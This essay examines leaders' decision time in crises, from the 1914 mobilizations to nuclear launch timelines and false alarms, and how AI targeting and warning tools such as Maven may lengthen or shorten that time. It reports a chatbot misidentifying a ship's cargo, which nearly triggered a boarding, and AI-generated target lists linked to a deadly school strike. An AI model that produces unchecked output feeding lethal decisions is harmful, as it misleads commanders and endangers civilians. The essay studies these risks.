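Wilhelm and his cousin, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia, also exchanged telegrams in English, signed "Willy" and "Nicky." One telegram delayed Russia's general mobilization by a day. On the evening of July 29, after hearing from Wilhelm, Nicholas canceled the general mobilization he had just approved and ordered one against Austria-Hungary alone. The next day his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, helped persuade him to order general mobilization again. Holsti recounts that Sazonov then telephoned the army's chief of staff, told him he could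 now smash his telephone, and advised him to disappear for the rest of the day.

Officials in Germany and Austria-Hungary also made it harder for their rulers to reconsider. At 3 a.m. on July 30, after learning of Russia's partial mobilization, Bethmann demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. But that day the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia at once and promised that Germany would follow. In Vienna, Conrad ordered mobilization a day ahead of schedule in case his emperor changed his mind.

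On July 31 two more telegrams between Wilhelm and Nicholas crossed. In the versions printed in Historia's *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Wilhelm wrote that Nicholas could still keep the peace by stopping his military measures. Nicholas wrote that stopping them was "technically impossible," but promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while negotiations with Austria-Hungary continued. The promise did not help because the German army had no plan to mobilize and then wait.

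Grey made his strongest offer the same day. He said that if Germany put forward a reasonable proposal and France and Russia rejected it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Grey should have said this six or seven days earlier. In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that the offer came too late, but sees a more basic failure in the fact that hardly anyone in any capital had worked out what a settlement would contain, or how Austria-Hungary could get satisfaction while Serbia kept its sovereignty.

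### How preparations became a deadline

Mobilization meant calling up reservists, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by rail. It could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, with Russia mobilizing more slowly. Its war plan, known as the Schlieffen Plan, therefore sent most of the army west to defeat France quickly, leaving the east lightly defended. Each day that Russia mobilized before Germany did left Germany less time to defeat France.

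Russia thus had a reason to start its preparations early and hide them. On July 24 and 25 its leaders approved measures short of mobilization that would speed up a later call-up, and the orders went out that night. A Russian document from 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm an enemy's fears during such preparations. Because diplomacy could serve as cover, genuine offers were harder to recognize. On July 27 Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and at about the same time he cabled Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg, in Jervis and colleagues, finds it still unclear what Sazonov was prepared to offer.

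Some of the signals were unintentional. When Nicholas approved plans to mobilize the Black Sea fleet, he added "and Baltic" by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that mobilizing the Baltic fleet was a hostile act toward Germany. Wilhelm knew that Russian torpedo boats were practicing in the Baltic. He calculated that they could close the straits out of it within sixteen hours, and ordered his own fleet home.

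Van Evera estimates that governments usually detected signs of each other's secret preparations in 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one or two days, so starting first could gain a country at most two to four days. Many leaders thought that was enough to matter. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The Prussian war minister, by contrast, thought Germany could safely start mobilizing two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first.

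Sazonov had hoped that mobilizing only in the south would frighten Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. Russia's generals said that they had no plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways if Russia later had to mobilize against Germany too. They may have exaggerated the difficulty, because they expected Germany to attack anyway. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on July 30. Rumors reached Berlin late that night, and reliable confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. By 1 p.m. Germany had ordered its own preliminary measures, and it then sent Russia a twelve-hour ultimatum.

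German mobilization led straight to war because the army planned to seize Liège immediately. The fortified Belgian city lay on railways the army needed to reach France, and German planners wanted to take it before the Belgians could prepare its defenses or blow up the bridges and tunnels. They kept this secret even from Bethmann. German troops entered Luxembourg on August 1, the day Germany ordered full mobilization. British leaders did not realize that German mobilization meant an immediate attack, so they saw less need to restrain Russia. They kept working on proposals for talks to be held after the armies had mobilized, but the German plan left no time for them.

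### Time in the leaders' messages

Holsti looked for evidence of this pressure in what the leaders wrote. He used the published diplomatic documents of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain from June 27 to August 4. He divided them into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of material, so the periods near the end were much shorter. Coders recorded how the writers described time and each country's options, with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

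Holsti expected leaders under stress to treat time as more important and to think more about the immediate future than the distant one. To test the first part, he ranked the periods by how often time appeared in the documents as a factor in decisions, then compared those before July 29 with those after. His statistic, *U*, counts how often a period from one group ranks out of place among those from the other. It is zero if the groups do not overlap, so a low value is evidence of a real change. Time did become more prominent in the last week.

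Leaders also tended to believe that they and their allies had no options left, but that their opponents still had time to stop the war. Wilhelm told Nicholas that the tsar could still avert disaster. He also thought that a serious word from Britain to Russia and France would calm things at once. Grey wrote that mediation could begin if only Germany would "press the button."

Other hypotheses were about communication, including whether there would be too many messages to handle, though Holsti did not settle on a measure of overload. A delay to even one message could do harm. On July 21 the French ambassador in Berlin cabled that Germany was taking preliminary military measures, but the message did not reach Paris until July 28. Joffre concluded that the Germans had been preparing unnoticed for at least a week.

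Politicians often claim to have no choice in order to shift blame, so these documents may not show what they thought. Holsti checked for this and found that messages meant only for a government's inner circle followed much the same pattern as the rest. Stress is harder to separate from good judgment, because deadlines really were getting closer and a calm official would also have mentioned time more often.

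Holsti and his colleagues later studied the messages of October 1962 for comparison. Kennedy's advisers also felt short of time, but they tried to give Khrushchev more time as well as themselves. Each side read the other's moves fairly accurately, so when one slowed down, the other usually recognized it and did the same. Two crises are too few to show whether this kept the peace, but the 1962 case shows that leaders who feel hurried do not always hurry their opponents.

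### Did leaders lose control or choose war?

Schelling used 1914 as an example of how military technology can reward haste. In *The Guns of August*, the historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but says it had considerable value during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

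Van Evera traces the schedules to a belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, but European officers argued the opposite. The French general Ferdinand Foch calculated that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute they would fire 10,000 more, so he concluded that faster guns helped the attack. He ignored that defenders could shoot from trenches at men crossing open ground. Van Evera argues that if leaders had understood the defenders' advantage, they could have let a rival mobilize first without fearing that they would lose the war.

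The German historian Fritz Fischer thought the German government had wanted a war before Russia completed its rearmament in 1917. At a meeting with Wilhelm in December 1912, Moltke had called for war, "the sooner the better." The participants postponed it, partly so that Germany could first widen a canal for its largest battleships, which would take until the summer of 1914. A chapter in *Beginning the Great War* (2014) argues that the same leaders then carried out a careful but disastrously miscalculated plan. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war.

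In Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg disputes Fischer's view that Germany bore the main responsibility. He argues that Germany's military preparations after 1912 were modest and that some French and Russian leaders also thought war was better now than later. On August 6, after the war had begun, Poincaré worried that Germany might accept American mediation and escape defeat. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies in the same forum that the similarity between the two sides is misleading. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement, while France and Russia prepared for war because they correctly expected one within days.

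Trachtenberg argues that Bethmann became interested in a settlement only when Russian mobilization made a large war look likely. The same preparations therefore both started serious bargaining and ended it, so timetables did not interrupt negotiations that were otherwise going well. If Russia had prepared more slowly, there would have been more time to talk, but Germany might have felt less need to.

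Leaders could also delay their armies when they had a political reason. Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometers behind the border so that nobody could blame France for starting the war (1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*). Bethmann held back German mobilization until Russia had mobilized, although the Prussian war ministry was indignant about losing a day. These delays are good evidence against the idea that railway schedules left politicians powerless. Both men accepted them to make their countries look like the injured party, which mattered more to them than another day of negotiation.

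The most convincing account combines the two views. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes Bethmann's policy as a "calculated risk". He backed a local war against Serbia, knowing that it might become a continental one, and the mobilization plans then left him almost no time to change course when the gamble failed. On this reading, an earlier warning from Britain might have mattered a great deal, whereas it would at most have changed the timing if German leaders had already settled on a continental war.

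### How rare is pre-emption?

Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. He counted only three in a century, including 1914. One explanation, from the Carnegie Council essay that cites him, is that rivals have a reason to wait because they can rarely be sure whether each other's preparations are for attack or defense.

It is debatable whether the war in 1914 was pre-emptive. Even Van Evera, who emphasizes the pressure to move first, calls it pre-emptive only "in some modest measure." Russia mobilized partly to get ahead of Germany, and Germany attacked Liège before Belgium could prepare its defenses. But Germany also feared that Russia would be stronger in later years.

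Reiter's count shows that few wars begin this way, but not how often a crisis in which both sides fear attack leads to war, because it leaves out crises that ended peacefully, such as that of October 1962. If there had been six such crises, three wars would mean that half of them ended in pre-emption. If there had been sixty, the figure would be 5 percent. Holsti added that even if only one crisis in ten led to war as the 1914 crisis did, nobody with modern weapons could be complacent.

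### What more time could have done

Another month of secrecy would probably have changed little, because only Vienna and Berlin would have known about the extra time. Telling the other powers sooner, within the same 37 days, might have helped more. If Austria-Hungary had shown them its demands when they were ready on July 12, Grey would have had 18 days before Russia's general mobilization instead of six. The Germans might have learned before committing themselves that Britain was likely to fight, and the Russians could have bargained before they felt they had to prepare for war.

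Such bargaining would still have needed governments that wanted a settlement and believed that waiting was safe. Austria-Hungary was trying to avoid a settlement. Holsti wrote that the ability to delay a response keeps the peace only if leaders value the delay and believe that their opponents do too. No country in 1914 could destroy its enemy's power to fight back with a sudden blow, and the war lasted more than four years. But in the final week leaders increasingly believed that their rivals could strike such a blow and intended to, so they went to war to save a few days.

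## What can leaders decide when a warning gives them only minutes?

Ballistic missiles have cut the time between warning and attack from days, as in 1914, to half an hour or less. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired by a submarine near the coast arrives sooner. A government that wants to launch its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them must complete every step from detection to launch within that time.

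### Counting the minutes

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a disarmament specialist, worked out how the United States would use the half hour after a Russian launch. A satellite would detect the missiles' hot exhaust after one minute. Warning crews would have three more minutes to report how confident they were that North America was under attack. Officers might need another five to get the president and any available advisers on a call, and one to brief the president. Once the president had decided, it would take about five minutes to confirm the president's identity, send the order and let launch crews check its codes. The missiles would need five more minutes to leave their silos.

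The table subtracts the time these steps take from 27 minutes, Blair's earliest time for the first explosions, and from 12 minutes, the assumed flight time of a submarine's missile.

| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detection | −1 | −1 |
| Assessment | −3 | −3 |
| Reaching the president | −5 | −5 |
| Briefing | −1 | −1 |
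| Sending and checking the order | −5 | −5 |
| Firing the land-based missiles | −5 | −5 |
| Decision time | 7 minutes | −8 minutes |

If missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, the president would have ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives a similar estimate of less than ten minutes. Ground radars would not confirm the attack until between minutes 10 and 15. With a 27-minute flight, the president might therefore have only two minutes left after learning that radar had confirmed the satellite warning.

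The usual steps would take eight minutes longer than the submarine missile's flight. The president would have two minutes to decide if he answered the phone at once and only the first few land-based missiles had to launch in time. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call about such a missile. Odom told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had reported with high confidence that it would land off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

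### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1968 history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, called it "the best military answer" to Soviet submarines that might attack missile silos. The option later became part of American war plans.

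Supporters of launching before an attack lands argue that an enemy is less likely to attack missiles that may be gone when its warheads arrive. Congress asked for a study of how to give presidents more time. For that study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) interviewed 33 specialists and ran two tabletop exercises. They recommended keeping the ability to respond within minutes, because it complicates an enemy's planning and a president can choose not to use it. They acknowledged that haste makes miscalculation more likely. They also wrote that further research should include more former political leaders, who know most about how such a choice would feel.

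The seven-minute deadline applies only to land-based missiles. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers attack hours later. A president who waits may lose most of the land-based missiles but can still retaliate, as long as someone with authority survives and can reach the submarines. Chambers and colleagues therefore wanted to protect communications as well as weapons. When they considered decision time, an attack on the national leadership worried them most.

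Soviet planners relied on waiting more than Americans realized. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating, which a government commission recommended in the late 1960s. If an alarm looked serious, the top leaders would confer and could issue a "preliminary command." This switched on the links that could carry a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

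The Soviet Union never tried to explain this procedure to Washington, so the procedure did little to create the mutual confidence that Schelling called "double security." Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed and that the new wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

### Four false alarms

American warning crews often handled ambiguous signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, reports 147 conferences in 18 months to assess detections of possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior officers, and none led to the conference that includes the president.

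One of the four occurred on November 9, 1979, when live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a simulated Soviet mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at two other command centers, who received some data directly from the sensors, saw within a minute that the satellites and radars were working but had detected nothing. Brown wrote that they had judged the attack false in less than six minutes and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane did take off, but the president was not aboard.

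Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter five days later, after the American press had reported the alarm. He called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger." The Pentagon's draft reply described his claims as "inaccurate and unacceptable," according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

The alarm of June 3, 1980, lasted much longer, although officers doubted it almost from the start. NORAD tested its lines to other command centers by continually sending messages with zeros in place of the number of attacking missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and then, eighteen seconds later, 200. In less than two minutes the command told bomber crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed, as Brown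 told Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The sensors had again detected nothing, and the command centers' screens showed different numbers.

The bomber crews' alert still took 33 minutes to end. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the timeline and found no reasonable explanation for the delay. Within about three minutes, NORAD had reported no sign of an attack. Twenty-one minutes after that, a Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater said the conference was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. When the fault recurred on June 6, the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again.

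Brzezinski may have come close to recommending retaliation during one of these alarms. In a memoir quoted by the Archive, the former defense secretary Robert Gates recalls that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski, who believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide, was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 3, 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call better. If Gates's account is right, the duty officers' doubts were slow to reach the White House.

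Brown told Carter that officials should fix the system "with a minimum of publicity." Neither Brown's memo nor the Senate report mentions any contact with Moscow during the June alarms.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation of a launch, decided the alarm was false and told his superiors. Michael O'Hanlon writes in the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* that the system showed five missiles about 20 minutes from impact and had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger. Even if he had reported the alarm as genuine, Podvig's account of the procedure suggests that Soviet leaders would probably have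 waited for explosions before ordering a launch. There is no sign that anyone asked Washington what was happening.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the flight weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated. The briefcase allows leaders to confer and send the preliminary command, so opening it still left Yeltsin several steps from a launch. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

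Negotiation did almost nothing to end these alarms. In the American cases, officers could compare a suspicious display with independent sensors. Petrov could rely on little more than his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin. Diplomacy could help only beforehand, through advance notices like Norway's or by making an attack seem unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension made officers skeptical in November 1979. In the checking formula, low tension had reduced *p*, the probability that a warning was real. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarizes, argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse during a serious dispute with Moscow.

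### Able Archer 83

Relations were far worse six weeks after Petrov's alarm, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practiced going to nuclear war. The Soviet Union had recently shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, from where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

In O'Hanlon's account, NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and Soviet forces readied real ones in response. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised his superiors not to raise their own alert. In 1990 a presidential intelligence board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

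In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that the near miss is a myth. The story relies heavily on RYaN, a Soviet program to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles found that it was still a research project in 1983. In 1981, the year before he became the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov told East Germany's security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war." Miles argues that Western officials could have sincerely believed in a near disaster, and left plenty of documents about it, even if none occurred.

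Other documents show that Soviet leaders did fear an attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began watching for a nuclear strike in 1981. In a speech after that, Andropov told its officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the speech, says that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike in 1983 "to varying degrees." But officials can fear an attack in general without believing that a particular exercise is the start of one. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but only thin evidence that they considered pre-emption that November.

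Perroots also had more time, because the exercise lasted days and he was interpreting Soviet preparations rather than missiles already in flight. He could leave the American alert unchanged and see what the Soviets did next. A president with seven minutes to decide would not have had the same option.

### Would a machine have done worse?

O'Hanlon concludes that human restraint prevented disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer. He argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines of the time might have chosen nuclear war in all three. He adds that people will not always show restraint and that a very good AI system might be more cautious than some of them.

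These cases support O'Hanlon's conclusion less than they seem to. In 1962 Kennedy and most of his advisers needed several days to turn away from an air strike. That is better evidence for giving people time than for trusting their instincts when they have no time. O'Hanlon also assumes that Soviet doctrine in 1983 probably called for immediate retaliation, but Podvig describes a procedure designed to avoid it. If Miles is right about Able Archer, Perroots's advice was sensible but did not prevent a war.

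Four false alarms are also too few to show that people are reliable. If each had a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be a 41 percent chance that all four ended peacefully. If the risk was 5 percent each time, that chance would be 81 percent. The peaceful record is therefore weak evidence about whether the system is fairly safe or very dangerous. It is also subject to survivorship bias, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no one to record it.

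People caused or prolonged some of the errors. In 1979 someone connected a test computer to the live warning system, and in 1995 officials failed to pass on Norway's notice. On June 3, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer followed instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. A program with the same instructions would also have alerted them, but one that compared NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data could have flagged the error in seconds. After the incident, the command told its officers to make that comparison themselves under most conditions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military is now exploring AI for combining data from different sensors.

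Petrov's judgment is harder to automate because he relied on more than the satellite data. He reasoned that an American first strike with only five missiles made little sense. Engineers could write that rule into a program, but they would have to think of it before the alarm. The rule could also be wrong. O'Hanlon points out that another officer might have taken five missiles for an attack on the Soviet leadership.

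Hart and Goldwater were confident that the human part of the system had worked in June 1980, because officers recognized the false data and took no irrevocable step. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project finds the same half hour less reassuring, because the officers kept working through their procedures despite good evidence that no attack was under way. The project suggests they might have stopped sooner if their checklist had included an option such as "I don't trust this thing."

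## Which parts of buffer time does AI shorten, and which might it lengthen?

AI can lengthen buffer time by speeding up a government's own checking, briefing and planning, which leaves its leaders longer to decide. It can also shorten buffer time by speeding up an attack, which leaves the other side less time to respond. The same program may do both, because software that helps one army find targets quickly also leaves its enemy less time to move them.

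The earlier tank example shows how the two effects combine. The defender had six days of buffer time and spent four of them checking, briefing and sending orders. Suppose AI lets the defender do this work in two days, but also lets the attacker organize its advance faster, so that the tanks could cross the border in seven days instead of ten.

| Who uses AI | Buffer time | Checking, briefing and orders | Decision time |
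|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 6 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Defender only | 6 days | 2 days | 4 days |
| Attacker only | 3 days | 4 days | −1 day |
| Both sides | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |

If both sides use AI, the defender's staff works twice as fast, but its leaders have half as long to decide because AI also saves the attacker three days. If AI saved the attacker only one day, the defender's leaders would have three days to decide, more than they had without AI. Whether leaders gain or lose time depends on which stages AI speeds up, and for which side.

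### Noticing a threat

Earlier detection is the simplest way for AI to lengthen buffer time. Armed forces collect more images than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Software can pick out the few images that show a column of tanks. If it finds them three days before an analyst would have, the defender has three more days to respond.

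Public data can give warning too. A Chinese firm says it combined ship and flight records to locate more than 100 American warships around the start of February 2026, about four weeks before the United States attacked Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American officials doubt such firms can penetrate stealth communications but still find their rise worrying.

The same information can help an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to track American naval forces from public sources and compile targeting material, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

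Better tracking would do the most harm if it exposed the forces that allow a government to wait. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how drones might follow mobile missile launchers and how sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. A country that expected to lose these weapons would have more to fear from delay (*D* in the checking formula). But Horowitz doubts that AI alone can expose them. An attacker would have to follow every launcher at once, pass on the locations and strike before any of them moved. Submarines would also be hard to track because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly.

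### Checking what it means

A warning crew then has to separate real threats from false ones. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

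In a nuclear alarm, faster software could save only a few minutes. In Bruce Blair's timeline, detection, assessment and briefing together take five of the 27 minutes before the first explosions. If AI eliminated those five minutes, the president would have 12 minutes to decide instead of seven. Even then, if the missile came from a nearby submarine, the usual steps would take three minutes longer than its flight. Reaching the president, sending the order and firing the missiles would take as long as before, and ground radars cannot confirm an attack until the incoming missiles come into view. AI could probably do more good by making the assessment more reliable than by making it faster.

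That reliability is hard to test. Horowitz points out that there are no recordings of large nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train the software on simulated ones. An enemy might also learn to fool it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime data and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

AI can also speed up a mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer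 into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war."

The officials caught the error late, but boarding a ship takes time to arrange. A missile strike based on the same report might have left no time to catch the error. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

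Attribution may take longer because AI makes evidence easier to forge. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts considered a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Such a video could lead Congress and the public to demand a tougher response before anyone had shown it was fake, so officials would have to check more evidence in less time.

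### From target to strike in Iran

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for targeting. This decision-support system gathers information, identifies targets and proposes options, but leaves the decision to a person. According to CSIS, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024.

Image-recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, and the program compares the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or other weapon that could strike it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion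 of Iraq.

The United States began its attack on Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools turned work that usually took hours or days into seconds, and that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). He said the purpose was to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react." By saving American commanders time, Maven also left Iranian commanders less time to respond.

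It is unclear how much of the campaign's pace came from AI. CSIS writes that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the United States could have managed before Maven. But the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Over the 38 days, American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before. On later days, the supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets may have mattered more than the speed of the software.

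The 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites. Losing them slows a government down, and leaders who cannot receive reports or reach their own forces may also be unable to order a ceasefire, even if their diplomats arrange one.

Longer target lists also leave less time to check each entry. If a team of 20 worked around the clock on 1,000 targets for a day, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. A team of 2,000 could give each one 48 hours of work. The teams in the Iran war may have been much larger than 20, but the time per target still falls whenever the list grows faster than the staff.

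On the first day of the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that Central Command preliminarily concluded that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI chooses targets badly, and better evidence that fast software does not help if nobody has time to notice an outdated map. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, leaving few people to do the work (The Decoder).

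Other armed forces are adopting the same tools. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

### Proposing what to do

Some programs go beyond targets and draft whole plans. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system tasked with building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. A former technology chief for Maven has said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and plan a response.

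A list of options can influence the choice even if everything on it is accurate. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. When the alternative to fighting on was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported the strike. When it was a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent did. When people then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

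The survey did not test AI, but software that drew up a president's options could unintentionally produce the same effect. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that such lists may neglect creative responses. In 1962, a good program might have suggested a blockade on the first morning of the crisis. But advisers in a hurry could also assume that a tidy list is complete.

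### Acting without another order

Automating execution, the last stage, can remove a leader's final chance to stop. How dangerous this is depends on what the automated action does to the other side. Defenders of a computer network may have only seconds to act, so it makes sense to let software block suspicious traffic or disconnect an infected machine. This doesn't shorten a rival's time to decide, as long as the software acts only on the defender's own network. Software that struck back at the apparent source would be much riskier, because the source might be a third country's hijacked computer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also warns against blinding a nuclear-armed opponent's networks, because that might trigger an automatic response.

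The best-known example of such a response is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. In the account that Horowitz finds most common, the system would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order. A system like this can give leaders more time, because if they trust it to retaliate after their deaths, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But an error in the machine could start a war after the people who might have caught it had lost contact.

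Uncrewed weapons raise a similar problem because nobody aboard can question a faulty order, although a weapon that can survive an attack may let a government wait. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though experts disagree about whether it exists. The United States chose not to develop an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber, but the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions on uncrewed conventional weapons. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk" (CSIS).

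### AI in nuclear command and control

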